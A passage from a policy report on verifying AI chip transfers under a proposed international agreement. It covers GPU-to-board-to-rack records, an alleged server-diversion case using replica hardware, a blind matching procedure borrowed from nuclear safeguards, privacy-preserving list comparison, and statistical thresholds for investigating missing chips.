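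### Racks, boards and replaced parts

The GPU has to be the unit of account, even when the shipping papers list racks. In a GB200 NVL72, the rack, its boards and its 72 GPUs all have separate identifiers. The sender therefore has to supply a parent-and-child record, which links each GPU to its board and each board to its rack, to show where each GPU is.

The links change whenever someone replaces a part. Suppose that rack R1 holds 72 GPUs on 36 boards, and that board B17, which carries GPUs G33 and G34, fails under warranty. The maker sends board B90, with G201 and G202, as a replacement. The record for one GPU on each board might look like this:

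| GPU | Board | Location | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G33 | B17 | Rack R1 | 1 March | 5 May |
| G33 | B17 | Parts store, same site | 5 May | 8 May |
| G33 | B17 | In transit | 8 May | 12 May |
| G33 | B17 | Repair centre | 12 May | – |
| G201 | B90 | Parts store, same site | 4 May | 5 May |
| G201 | B90 | Rack R1 | 5 May | – |

The rack contains 72 working GPUs before and after the repair. The site's account rises to 74 on 4 May, when the new board arrives, and returns to 72 on 8 May, when the failed board leaves. A record of racks alone would show no change, so the owner could report a fault that didn't exist, receive two new GPUs and keep the old pair undeclared. With the record above, G33 and G34 stay on the site's account until it ships them, and the inspectorate can check whether the repair centre received them.

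The record needs to link each GPU to its board as well as each board to its rack. If the repair centre replaced only GPU G33 and returned board B17 to service, the board would keep its serial number but carry a different GPU. Nuclear operators face the same problem when they exchange fuel rods within an assembly.

Failed GPUs are the hardest to identify, because a dead chip may be unable to sign a reply. The inspectorate would have to rely on the printed serial number, the last successful attestation record and the repair centre's examination of the board. A diverter could keep a working GPU and send back scrap labelled with its serial number.

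As a possible safeguard, the maker could put G33's certificate on hold, a reversible form of revocation, as soon as the owner reported the GPU dead. NVIDIA's software displays a warning when it finds a certificate on hold, so the supposedly dead GPU would trigger one if anyone later attested it. This wouldn't help if the diverter never connected the GPU to a verifier.

Fleet Intelligence lists the GPUs in each server, which is part of what a parent-and-child record needs. But its enrolment and removal dates apply to the whole server, so an inspector would have to compare two reports to notice that someone had swapped a GPU.

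### The Super Micro case

A US criminal case suggests how well these kinds of evidence would hold up against determined deception. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

The indictment alleges that the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, that company posed as the end user while the defendants had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China without licences. To hide this, they allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, first for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. They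 allegedly reused some for a US Department of Commerce inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, prosecutors say, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

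AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts, but it doesn't establish every detail in the indictment or decide the case against the other two defendants.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

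If the replicas were as prosecutors describe them, they could have satisfied the two weaker kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Could a non-working replica supply it? | What a deceiver would need |
|---|---|---|
| Box label | Yes | A moved or copied label |
| Printed serial number | Yes | A moved or copied sticker |
| Serial number read electronically | No | A working server with an altered number |
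| Attestation record | No | A working computer that relays challenges to the real GPU |

Relaying would have been much harder to arrange than moving stickers. The buyers in China would have had to keep the GPUs connected and answer challenges whenever an inspector sent them. An inspector on site could also have stopped the relaying by disconnecting the server.

Switching on one server would have exposed a warehouse that held only replicas. Starting servers in a warehouse takes time and a suitable power supply, so inspectors would probably test only a sample. If one server in ten was a replica, inspectors would have to start 29, chosen at random from a large stock, for a 95% chance of finding at least one replica (1 − 0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.95).

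The inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves. The indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Prosecutors say a company auditor who should have been at one inspection was elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. Attestation would make such collusion harder, because the inspectorate could send the nonces and check the replies itself, regardless of who was at the warehouse.

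The alleged diversion took place after delivery, so better identification on arrival might not have prevented it. The servers apparently reached the Southeast Asian company before they went on to China, so the manufacturer's shipping record and the buyer's receiving record could both have been accurate on the day of delivery and agreed on every serial number. In accounting terms, the loss would have belonged in the buyer's material unaccounted for, but the replicas hid it from the people taking stock. A receiver would have to identify its chips as rigorously at each later stocktaking as on the day they arrived.

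## Matching the sender's list against the receiver's

Once the sender and receiver can both identify chips reliably, someone has to compare their lists. None of the proposals for chip agreements includes a procedure for this, so the one below was devised for this report. It mostly follows nuclear practice. The two big changes are that the receiver reads the chips without seeing the sender's list and that the deadlines are much shorter. The numbers of days are illustrative.

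The US National Source Tracking System is also a precedent for tracking objects individually. It covers the more dangerous sealed radioactive sources used in medicine and industry. The rule behind it, published in the Federal Register (2006), requires manufacturers to give each source a unique serial number. Licence holders must report every transfer and receipt, and reconcile the system's records with their actual stock once a year. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the sender's report must include each source's manufacturer, model and serial number, the shipping date and the estimated arrival date.

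### From advance notice to the books

1. At least 14 days before dispatch, the sender tells the inspectorate the destination, the number and models of the chips, and the expected dates of departure and arrival. The receiver confirms that it expects them.
2. The sender reads the identity of every chip while packing and signs a list. For each chip, the list gives the identity, model, firmware version, parent server and crate. The sender files this list with the inspectorate and doesn't show it to the receiver.
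3. The crates leave. By the end of the next working day, the sender reports the departure and deducts the chips from its account. The inspectorate adds them to a transit account.
4. The crates arrive. By the end of the next working day, the receiver reports how many there are and whether the seals are intact.
5. The receiver reads every chip and signs its own list.
6. The receiver files that list within seven days of the crates' arrival. If the crates haven't arrived seven days after the expected date, the inspectorate stops treating the chips as in transit.
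7. The inspectorate compares the two lists and assigns every identity to one of the classes defined below.
8. The inspectorate shows the receiver the sender's list. The receiver books the transfer at the sender's figure, then enters an adjustment for each chip that was missing or unexpected.

The 14 days' advance notice in the draft treaty would let the inspectorate catch some mistakes before anything moves. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) describes a workshop exercise in which an imaginary state reports an export and then learns from the IAEA that the recipient's code belongs to a decommissioned facility. With chips, the inspectorate could check the destination against its register of active sites two weeks before shipment.

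The next-day reports are modelled on the rules of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, which require the shipper to report by the close of the next working day and give the receiver ten days. A receiver that needs longer to measure can report the arrival first and the quantity later, within 45 days for highly enriched uranium and 60 days for low-enriched uranium. Separate reports would be useful for chips too, because the inspectorate would know within a day or so that the crates had arrived, even if reading the chips took a week. The NRC also requires each pair of shipper and receiver to number its transactions consecutively. If the inspectorate has reports for transfers 41 and 43 between two sites but not 42, it knows to ask for the missing one.

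The transit account lists chips on the road, which are in no site's account. It has no physical location, but it ensures that every declared chip is always on exactly one account. An inspector could check it on any day to see which chips were travelling, who had sent them and when they were due.

A warehouse that only checks seals would file the result of that check instead of a list. The next site to open the crates would compare what it finds with the last full list. A data centre could file the printed serial numbers within seven days and the attestation records after installation, provided that the attestation records also have a fixed deadline.

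### Reading the chips blind

On the NRC's transfer form, a receiver enters code B if it accepts the shipper's weights and E if it has made its own measurements. A receiver using B can repeat the shipper's values in its half of the form. For exports, the US database normally generates the receiver's half from the shipper's data, so a record of receipt can exist even if nobody abroad has written one.

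Import rules are stricter. In the version on FindLaw, a US licensee that receives one gram or more of plutonium, uranium-235 or uranium-233 from abroad must independently test the material's identity and quantity. Under a similar rule on CustomsMobile, a storage site that receives foreign spent fuel must verify the fuel's identity.

Copying is just as easy in a system that tracks individual items. An NRC blog announced that users of the source tracking system could now receive all transfers in a shipment by ticking a single box. The resulting record would look the same whether the user had checked every serial number or none.

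Let S be the set of chip identities on the sender's list and R the set on the receiver's. If the receiver copies the sender's packing list, R will equal S whatever is in the crates. R is evidence of what arrived only if the receiver compiles it from the contents of the crates.

Hiding the sender's list until the receiver has filed its own is a simple way to prevent copying. The carrier and customs officers still need papers, but these can give the number of crates, their weight, and the number and model of the chips without identifying each chip. Knowing that a shipment should contain 1,152 chips doesn't help a receiver invent 1,152 correct identities. The buyer will probably want the serial numbers for its warranty records, and it can have them once it has filed its list.

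Nuclear rules don't hide the shipper's values from the receiver. Even a US receiver that makes its own measurements enters those values on the same form, so its staff can know what result to expect. That may not matter much in a well-run laboratory, but staff receiving chips would be tempted to copy a list of over a thousand serial numbers instead of reading each one off the hardware.

If a buyer insists on a packing list with serial numbers, the inspectorate could have the sender add a few false ones. A receiver that copied the list would then report chips that don't exist. The false numbers would have to stay out of customs papers, where they might be illegal. They also wouldn't stop a sender from secretly emailing the true list to a receiver it was colluding with, although attestation would still require the receiver to get a fresh reply from each chip.

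### The classes of outcome

The comparison needs exact definitions, so that two inspectors with the same lists reach the same result. The inspectorate checks for duplicates first and then sorts the remaining identities:

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Duplicated | The identity appears twice on one list, or two sites report reading it at times when one chip couldn't have been at both |
| Matched | The identity appears once on each list, with the same attributes |
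| Matched with a changed attribute | The identity appears once on each list, but the model, firmware version or parent server differs |
| Still in transit | The identity is only on the sender's list, the receiver hasn't filed its final list, and the deadline hasn't passed |
| Missing | The identity is only on the sender's list, and the receiver has filed its final list or the deadline has passed |
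| Unexpected | The identity is only on the receiver's list |

Missing and unexpected chips are both unmatched identities. Chips still in transit are unmatched too, but only provisionally.

An attribute can differ between the two lists for ordinary reasons. Technicians often update firmware, and they may move a chip to another server during repairs. But a chip's model can't change, so if the sender lists an H200 and the receiver finds an H100 with the same identity, either one record is wrong or someone has put the identity on a different chip.

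One could instead give each pair of records a score. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes software that did this for nuclear shipments, using a shared ledger that participants could add to but not secretly alter. The software first required the batch name, the element and the two sites to agree. It then started with a score of 1 and subtracted penalties for differences in mass, date and number of items. It labeled pairs with a high enough score "matched" and lower-scoring pairs "partial".

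The two stages would suit chips, but the scoring should apply only to the attributes. A plutonium batch that is 40 g lighter on arrival may well be the same batch, whereas a chip whose identity number differs by one digit is, as far as the records show, a different chip. Software could flag the two numbers as similar, but pairing them automatically might hide a substitution.

### A worked example

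Suppose a factory ships 144 servers with eight chips each to a data centre. The factory lists 1,152 chips, and the data centre reads 1,151. The result depends on what the inspectorate compares:

| Unit compared | Sender | Receiver | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Servers | 144 | 144 | No difference |
| Chips, by count | 1,152 | 1,151 | One chip short |
| Chips, by identity | 1,152 | 1,151 | 1,149 match, 3 missing, 2 unexpected |

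In this invented case, all the discrepancies are in one server. It left the factory with eight chips and arrived with five of them, two chips that weren't on the factory's list, and an empty slot. The other 143 servers arrived as listed.

The counts differ by only one because the two unexpected chips cancel out two of the missing ones:

1,152 − 1,151 = missing − unexpected = 3 − 2 = 1

The number of unmatched identities is the sum:

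missing + unexpected = 3 + 2 = 5

A missing chip and an unlisted chip cancel out in a count, but both show up as unmatched identities when the lists are compared. If someone had filled the empty slot with a third unlisted chip, both parties would have counted 1,152 chips, but six identities would have been unmatched. In the extreme case, the lists could differ by one in length and have no chip in common, which would leave 2,303 unmatched identities.

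Someone could exploit this to steal new chips by putting old or broken ones in their place. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. A technician at the factory might have removed three faulty chips after signing the list and had only two spares to replace them. If someone at the data centre typed in the printed serial numbers and swapped two digits, the comparison would show one missing chip and one unexpected chip, even though the right chip was in the server. Attestation would rule out the typing mistake, because software would read the identity directly from the chip's certificate.

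The books should record each of the five mismatched chips individually. The receiver enters 1,152 chips, subtracts the three missing ones and adds the two unexpected ones, giving 1,151. A single adjustment of −1 would give the same total but hide most of the discrepancies. The three missing chips go back to the inspectorate's transit account, marked as missing, so that they stay on record after the receiver subtracts them. They remain there until someone explains what happened.

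### Split shipments, late arrivals and returns

Suppose the same 144 servers travel on two flights, with 96 on the first and 48 on the second. When the first arrives as listed, 768 chips match and 384 are still in transit. The receiver has to mark its first list as partial, because otherwise the inspectorate would classify those 384 as missing. Each flight also needs its own arrival date, or the receiver could keep the transfer open indefinitely by saying more crates were coming.

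A data centre might also unload crates from two suppliers on the same day and file one list for both shipments. The inspectorate should compare that list with every open transfer to the site before it calls a chip unexpected. A chip from supplier A that turned up in supplier B's crate would then match A's list.

Merging is much harder with nuclear material in bulk form, and Frazar and colleagues left this kind of re-batching for later research. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg, 2015) looked at using container numbers to help IAEA staff match transfers that their software can't. A chip keeps its identity when it changes crates, so the crate number matters less, but it can still show where a mix-up happened.

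Late shipments are harder to deal with, because most are probably just delayed. But transport is also when thieves have the best opportunity. According to the American Nuclear Society, the IAEA's incident database contains 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material from 1993 to 2025, and almost 55% happened during authorised transport. In the past decade, the share was nearly 70%. Radioactive sources and AI chips attract different thieves, but both are valuable and easier to take from a lorry than from a guarded site.

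The prototype by Frazar and colleagues initially allowed 60 days between shipment and receipt before it applied a penalty. That would be too long for chips, given how soon 1,152 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit. The inspectorate should therefore classify chips as missing seven days after their expected arrival, even if the carrier says they're on the way. It might grant an extension if customs officers confirm they are holding the crates. If the chips arrive later, the inspectorate can reclassify them as matched but should keep the entry listing them as missing, since repeated late arrivals on one route might be worth examining.

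Sometimes a shipment turns back. In another exercise that Gilligan and colleagues describe, a ship returns to port with mechanical trouble two weeks after the state has reported the export. With chips, it would be better for the sender to file a receipt for its own goods than to delete the export report. The sender would also read every chip again, because something could have happened to the crates' contents during the two weeks they were out of its hands.

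The NRC lets parties replace or delete an entire transaction record before the reporting period closes if both agree, which is convenient for fixing typing mistakes. In a chip agreement, however, this rule would let two parties erase a discrepancy together, so corrections should add a new entry and leave the old one visible.

A repair is best treated as two transfers, one in each direction. A data centre might send eight chips to a repair centre and get back five of them plus three replacements, a substitution that a count alone would miss. The repair centre lists all eight chips it sends back, so they match on arrival, and the three originals it kept stay on its own account. If the inspectorate compared the returning chips with the outbound list instead, it would wrongly report three missing chips and three unexpected ones.

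Matching has to work at a large scale. The IAEA receives reports of about 500,000 domestic and foreign transfers of nuclear material a year, according to Gilligan and colleagues. Its software could automatically match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones, and some unmatched transfers stay open for years or decades. Chip transfers should be easier to match because each chip has a unique identity, but an inspectorate that handled 10 million chip movements a year and matched 99% automatically would still have 100,000 unmatched. It would be worth agreeing early on a common format for chip identities.

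### Matching without revealing a state's holdings

The inspectorate needs only the sender's and receiver's lists to check a shipment. But if it keeps every list, it can add them up and work out what each site has. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a general tradeoff in which states believe that the transparency needed to show compliance makes them less secure. A state might accept that an inspectorate knows about its commercial data centres but not want other states to learn how many chips its intelligence agencies have.

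Sharing the records among states would be worse. Frazar and colleagues designed their system so that other participants would see only which site had submitted a record, when, and whether it had matched. But because of a limitation in the software they used, their prototype could match records only if every state authority could read the others' records. They acknowledge that such access wouldn't be feasible in today's safeguards system.

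The shipper and receiver could each send the inspectorate hashes of the serial numbers, which it would compare without seeing the numbers themselves. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards.

This fails because the inspectorate, or anyone who stole the hashes, could try every possible serial number. Suppose serial numbers have 13 digits, so there are 10<sup>13</sup> possible numbers. A good gaming graphics card can compute about 10 billion hashes per second with SHA-256, a common hash function, so it would try them all in about 17 minutes. If the maker issues numbers in sequence, the search would be faster.

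Adding a publicly known random number to each input doesn't help much, since the attacker can add it to each guess. A deliberately slow hash function helps more. If each guess took a tenth of a second, one processor core would need over 30,000 years to try all 10<sup>13</sup>. But someone with a list of 10 million real serial numbers could try them all in less than 12 days. Using the chips' public keys as identifiers has a similar weakness. There are too many possible keys to guess, but the maker and previous owners already know the real ones and could test those.

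Keyed commitments solve the guessing problem by adding a secret. The sender and receiver agree on a random key k for the transfer and don't tell the inspectorate. For each chip, they compute:

t = MAC(k, ID)

C = H(t, ID)

H is an ordinary hash function, and MAC is a keyed one whose output nobody can predict without k. Both parties send their values of C to the inspectorate. The same chip gives the same C on both lists, so the inspectorate can find the 1,149 matches and five unmatched entries, but it can't test guesses of chip IDs because it doesn't know k. If the inspectorate wants to inspect a particular chip, the holder reveals that chip's ID and t. The inspectorate can then check them against C, while the other chips' IDs remain hidden.

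Keeping the serial numbers secret complicates reconciliation. Two serial numbers that differ by one digit produce completely different values of C, so the inspectorate can no longer spot a likely typing mistake. The parties also have to commit to the model, firmware and parent server separately from the identity, because if one value covered everything, a routine firmware update would make a chip look both missing and unexpected. And if the key changes with every transfer, the inspectorate can't tell when the same identity appears in two shipments. Using one key for all transfers would solve that, but it would let the inspectorate follow each chip's movements without knowing its serial number.

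Keyed commitments also don't reveal where an unexpected chip came from. For that, the receiver's state might want to ask another state whether the chip is on its register, without revealing the chip's identity or seeing the whole register. Private set intersection is a family of methods for finding the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. One version uses secret numbers a and b:

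1. The asking state converts the chip's identity x into a mathematical object H(x), raises it to the power a and sends H(x)<sup>a</sup>.
2. The other state raises this to the power b and returns H(x)<sup>ab</sup>. It also sends H(y)<sup>b</sup> for every chip y on its register.
3. The asking state removes its own a, which leaves H(x)<sup>b</sup>, and looks for that value among the ones it received.

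The method relies on a kind of arithmetic in which raising to a power is easy but working out the secret power from the result is infeasible. The asking state can't test other serial numbers by itself because it doesn't know b, the other state's secret power. It would need the other state to process each guess, and the other state can stop after the two chips in question. The asking state does learn how many chips are on the register, unless the other state adds dummy entries.

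Private set intersection finds overlaps between the lists that states supply, but a state could leave a chip off its list. The inspectorate could require states to file commitments to their registers in advance and prove that they used the same registers in the search. Such proofs exist, but they would make the system slower and much more complicated.

The simplest option is to trust the inspectorate with the full lists, as states do with the IAEA for nuclear material. The inspectorate could then spot typing mistakes, duplicates and suspicious routes, but one successful hack could expose every state's holdings. For checking AI computations, Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre that the participating states verify together and that runs privacy-preserving computations. If states built one for that purpose, it could also compare chip lists and release only the results.

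Computing power would be a small part of the cost. The table gives rough estimates on one ordinary processor core, assuming a tenth of a millisecond for each power in the set intersection:

| Method | Task | Computing time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed commitments | Compare the 1,152-chip shipment | Well under a second | Managing keys, and less ability to spot mistakes and duplicates |
| Private set intersection | Look for two chips on a register of 3 million | About five minutes, plus roughly 100 MB of data | Both states have to take part, and proving that the register is complete is difficult |
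| Trusted inspectorate | Compare the 1,152-chip shipment | Well under a second | Protecting a database of every state's chips |

States could also combine the methods. They might give the inspectorate full lists for commercial sites, use keyed commitments for sensitive ones, and run a private set intersection only when an unexpected chip turns up.

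## Which discrepancies justify an investigation

Software can compare the sender's and receiver's lists in seconds, but an inspectorate then has to decide which unmatched identities to investigate. It needs to know whether a discrepancy is real, whether it is more than honest error would explain, and whether it is large enough to matter.

A discrepancy can pass one of these tests and fail another. If someone mistyped a serial number, no chip is missing. If a technician threw a chip away by mistake, the chip is missing, but a few such accidents will happen every year. If a hundred very old chips vanished, honest error might not explain the loss, but together they might have less computing power than one new server.

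### The US nuclear limits

The NRC combines a statistical test with a minimum mass, and a site has to investigate a shipper/receiver difference only if it exceeds both. The statistical limit is always twice the standard deviation of the difference. The minimum mass depends on how useful the material would be for a weapon:

| Material the site may hold | Minimum mass |
|---|---|
| Low strategic significance, such as fuel for power reactors | 500 g of uranium-235 |
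| Moderate strategic significance | 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233, or 300 g of uranium-235 |
| "Formula quantities", the most sensitive category | 50 g, or 0.5% of the container, lot or shipment if that is more |

These figures come from the summer 2026 eCFR text of *Part 74—Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, *Subpart D—Special Nuclear Material of Moderate Strategic Significance* and *Subpart E—Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*. They may change, because the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) describes a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations.

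The NRC puts different nuclear materials on one scale by counting a gram of plutonium or uranium-233 as 2.5 grams of uranium-235. A formula quantity is 5 kg on this scale, or 2 kg of plutonium. H100-equivalents similarly put different chips on one scale.

The 10 kg plutonium shipment in the earlier example would fall in the strictest category. The receiver found 40 g less than the shipper had stated, and the standard deviation of the difference was 36 g. The site wouldn't have to investigate, because 40 g is below both the statistical limit of 72 g and the minimum mass of 50 g (0.5% of 10 kg). If better instruments cut the standard deviation to 15 g, the statistical limit would fall to 30 g. Measurement error would then be unlikely to explain the missing 40 g, but the site still wouldn't have to investigate, because 40 g is below the minimum mass.

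The statistical half of the rule keeps sites with imprecise instruments from constantly investigating their own measurement errors. Even so, if those errors follow a normal distribution, about 4.6% of honest shipments will show a difference of more than twice the standard deviation in one direction or the other. The minimum mass excludes the differences that are too small to be worth investigating.

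The test reliably detects only losses larger than the limit. In the plutonium example, if someone took exactly 72 g, measurement error would push the observed difference below the limit about half the time. A thief would have to take about 130 g for the site to have a 95% chance of noticing.

The US rules treat countable items differently from measured quantities. In the strictest category, an item that is out of place or shows signs of tampering counts as an alarm whatever its mass, whereas a difference between two measurements has to exceed a threshold. According to the eCFR, a site that discovers a loss or theft also has to tell the NRC within an hour, but this deadline doesn't apply to inventory differences, the NRC's name for material unaccounted for. A missing chip is more like a missing drum than a 40 g difference between two laboratories' measurements.

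Even for items, the rules make some allowance for quantity. Sites in the moderate category may leave small items totalling up to one kilogram on the NRC's scale out of their item control programme. Sites in the strictest category check their items by sampling. The sample must give a 99% chance of detecting losses totalling 5 kg on the same scale, within three working days for the most easily stolen items and 30 or 60 days for items in a vault.

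### Declared exports and imports of chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) faces a problem closer to a chip inspectorate's, because it compares declarations from two different states. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and close precursors with few other uses, while many Schedule 3 chemicals have large commercial markets. Each state declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it traded with every other state each calendar year.

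The OPCW counts a discrepancy when the exporter's and importer's totals for a chemical differ by more than a fixed threshold, and it applies no statistical test. Its *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives thresholds of 1 kg, 100 kg and 1 tonne for different parts of Schedule 2, and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes the two usual cases. Either one state declares an amount above the threshold and the other declares nothing, or both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold.

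Most of the larger declared chemical transfers fail this test. For trade in 2023, OPCW (2025) counted 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states, of which 807 were above the threshold. Of these, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, which involved 89 states. The rate was similar in 2019, with 581 discrepancies among 817 transfers (71%), according to the Stimson Center.

With so many mismatches, a discrepancy is very weak evidence of cheating. Suppose that 70% of honestly declared transfers produce a discrepancy. Even if every diversion produced one too, finding a discrepancy would multiply the odds of a diversion by only about 1.4 (1/0.7). If just 1% of honestly declared transfers produced one, it would multiply the odds by 100.

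The causes listed in the OPCW's guidance are mostly mundane. Drafting errors are among the most frequent, such as typing the wrong figure, entering litres instead of kilograms, or confusing kilograms with tonnes. The entry "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Other discrepancies arise because one state declares the weight of a whole mixture and the other declares only the scheduled chemical in it. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can cause a discrepancy in both years.

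A misidentified chemical can cause more than one discrepancy. In an example from the guidance, State A declares exports of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, while State B declares imports of 20 tonnes, a gap of 35 tonnes. State A then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. This reduces the gap to 15 tonnes, which is below the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW no longer counts it as a discrepancy even though the remaining 15 tonnes are unexplained. An inspectorate for chips should be wary of a rule that lets a partial explanation close a case.

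Many of these causes would disappear if states reported individual chips. Nobody would confuse kilograms with tonnes, and a transit account would cover shipments on the road at New Year. But three of the causes in the guidance could easily affect chips:

- An exporter may name a country that the goods only pass through. Chip distributors often ship through regional hubs, so they could make the same mistake.
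- Goods may enter a free port or free trade zone without the knowledge of the state responsible for it. The state would then have no receipt to report.
- A state may apply a reporting threshold to each company instead of to the national total. In the OPCW's example, the exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state 2.6 tonnes, because some exporters were individually too small to report.

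National exemptions from reporting would be particularly damaging. If one state exempted companies that shipped fewer than 16 chips at a time, its trading partners would keep receiving chips that nobody had reported sending. A chip agreement would therefore need one reporting rule for all states.

Reporting transfers individually seems to help a lot. States declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and in 28 of them both sides had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. The comparison is imperfect because few sites handle Schedule 1 chemicals, and they presumably take more care over the paperwork. Still, 97% agreement on whether a transfer took place suggests that annual totals and inconsistent rules cause much of the 70% discrepancy rate.

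### Zero tolerance and its cost

The argument for investigating every missing chip is that each chip is individually identified. An apparent loss of 40 g of plutonium may be just measurement error, but a missing chip still exists somewhere unless somebody has destroyed it. The inspectorate can therefore ask who last had it and expect an answer.

With a tolerance, diverters would also know how many chips they could take without triggering an investigation. If inspectors ignored up to three missing chips per shipment, a dishonest warehouse manager could remove three from every shipment.

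The usual objection to investigating every discrepancy is that clerical errors would overwhelm the inspectorate. If it handled 10 million chip movements a year and clerical errors left one chip in 1,000 unmatched, it would have 10,000 unmatched chips a year. At two days of work each, it would need about 90 full-time investigators for these errors alone. The investigation of a real diversion might then be delayed while investigators worked through several hundred clerical errors ahead of it in the queue.

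Investigating every mismatch could also make the records less accurate. A receiver that reads every chip carefully will report some mismatches, so it would have a reason to avoid investigations by obtaining the sender's list and copying it instead. Hiding the list would make copying harder but wouldn't remove the incentive.

A missing chip should stay in the records as an open entry until someone explains the discrepancy. Keeping an entry open costs almost nothing, but sending inspectors is expensive. The inspectorate can therefore refuse to close any unexplained entry and still choose which ones its own inspectors investigate.

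A second reading would probably settle most cases with little effort. But by then the receiver has seen the sender's list and knows which identity it is supposed to find. The inspectorate should therefore accept a corrected entry only with a new attestation record or, if the chip can't produce one, an inspector's own reading.

### Honest errors in a shipment of 1,000 chips

To set a threshold, the inspectorate needs to know how many honest mistakes to expect. Suppose every shipment contains 1,000 chips, and each chip has a 0.1% chance of being missing from the receiver's list because of an honest mistake. The average shipment then has one missing identity. A typing mistake creates both a missing identity and an unexpected one, but the test below counts only missing identities, so it counts each typing mistake once.

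If mistakes are independent, the number in each shipment approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur. The chance of exactly k missing identities is:

P(k) = e<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>k</sup> / k!

Here λ, the expected number of missing identities, is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. About 37% of honest shipments would have no missing identities, 37% would have one, 18% two and 6% three. About 8% would have three or more by chance, and about 1.9% would have four or more.

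The same distribution gives the chance of detecting a diversion. If someone takes two chips and the inspectorate investigates at four, the diversion triggers an investigation only if at least two honest mistakes happen in the same shipment. The chance of that is 26%. The table covers other thresholds, with the false alarms per year for 10,000 honest shipments:

| Missing chips that trigger an investigation | False alarm probability | False alarms per year | Detection if 1 chip taken | 2 taken | 3 taken | 4 taken |
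|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 63.2% | 6,321 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 2,642 | 63.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 803 | 26.4% | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 190 | 8.0% | 26.4% | 63.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 37 | 1.9% | 8.0% | 26.4% | 63.2% |

Raising the threshold from three to four would mean about 600 fewer investigations a year, but the chance of detecting a theft of two chips would fall from 63% to 26%. No threshold in the table combines few false alarms with good detection of small thefts.

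The detection figures are also optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that a diverter can't control the honest mistakes. A dishonest receiver could correct every honest mistake, take exactly three chips from each shipment and always stay below a threshold of four.

Reducing the error rate works better than adjusting the threshold. If attestation cut honest errors from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected number of honest errors would fall to 0.1 per shipment. The inspectorate could then investigate whenever two or more chips were missing, with only a 0.47% chance of a false alarm per shipment. It would detect every theft of two or more chips from a single shipment, provided that the receiver reported honestly, and would have far fewer false alarms than with the old error rate and a threshold of four. A second reading that cleared nine out of ten honest errors would have the same effect.

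Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, however. Someone might skip a whole server or put a crate on the wrong lorry. Suppose the average is still one missing chip per shipment, but chips only go missing in servers of eight. The average shipment then has 1/8 of a missing server, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − e<sup>−0.125</sup> ≈ 11.8%

Each of those shipments would have at least eight missing chips, so a threshold of four would flag 11.8% of honest shipments instead of 1.9%. An inspectorate that used the Poisson table without checking for such clusters would get about six times as many false alarms as it planned for. Inspectors should probably record the number of missing chips and the number of servers or crates they came from.

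The inspectorate would have to estimate the 0.1% rate from experience, but if it used data from sites that were already diverting chips, it would treat their thefts as normal error. It could avoid this by running supervised trial shipments in which inspectors know exactly what is in every crate.

A record with unusually few errors may deserve attention too. At one honest error per 1,000 chips, a site that received ten shipments of 1,000 chips should have about ten errors, and the chance of it having none is e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. The staff may be very good at reading chips, or they may be copying the shipper's list. An inspector might want to watch them unpack the next shipment to find out which.

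### How many chips would be significant

Whether a loss is large enough to matter depends on what the missing chips could do. AI chips have no equivalent of the critical mass of nuclear material, and fewer chips can do the same computation given more time.

The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations per training run gives a starting point. Its figures imply that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. The number of H100-equivalents needed for a given run is therefore:

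N = C / (10^15 × t)

where C is the number of operations and t the time available in seconds. The results, rounded, are:

| Size of training run | In a week | In 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 operations | 1,700 | 390 | 130 | 32 |
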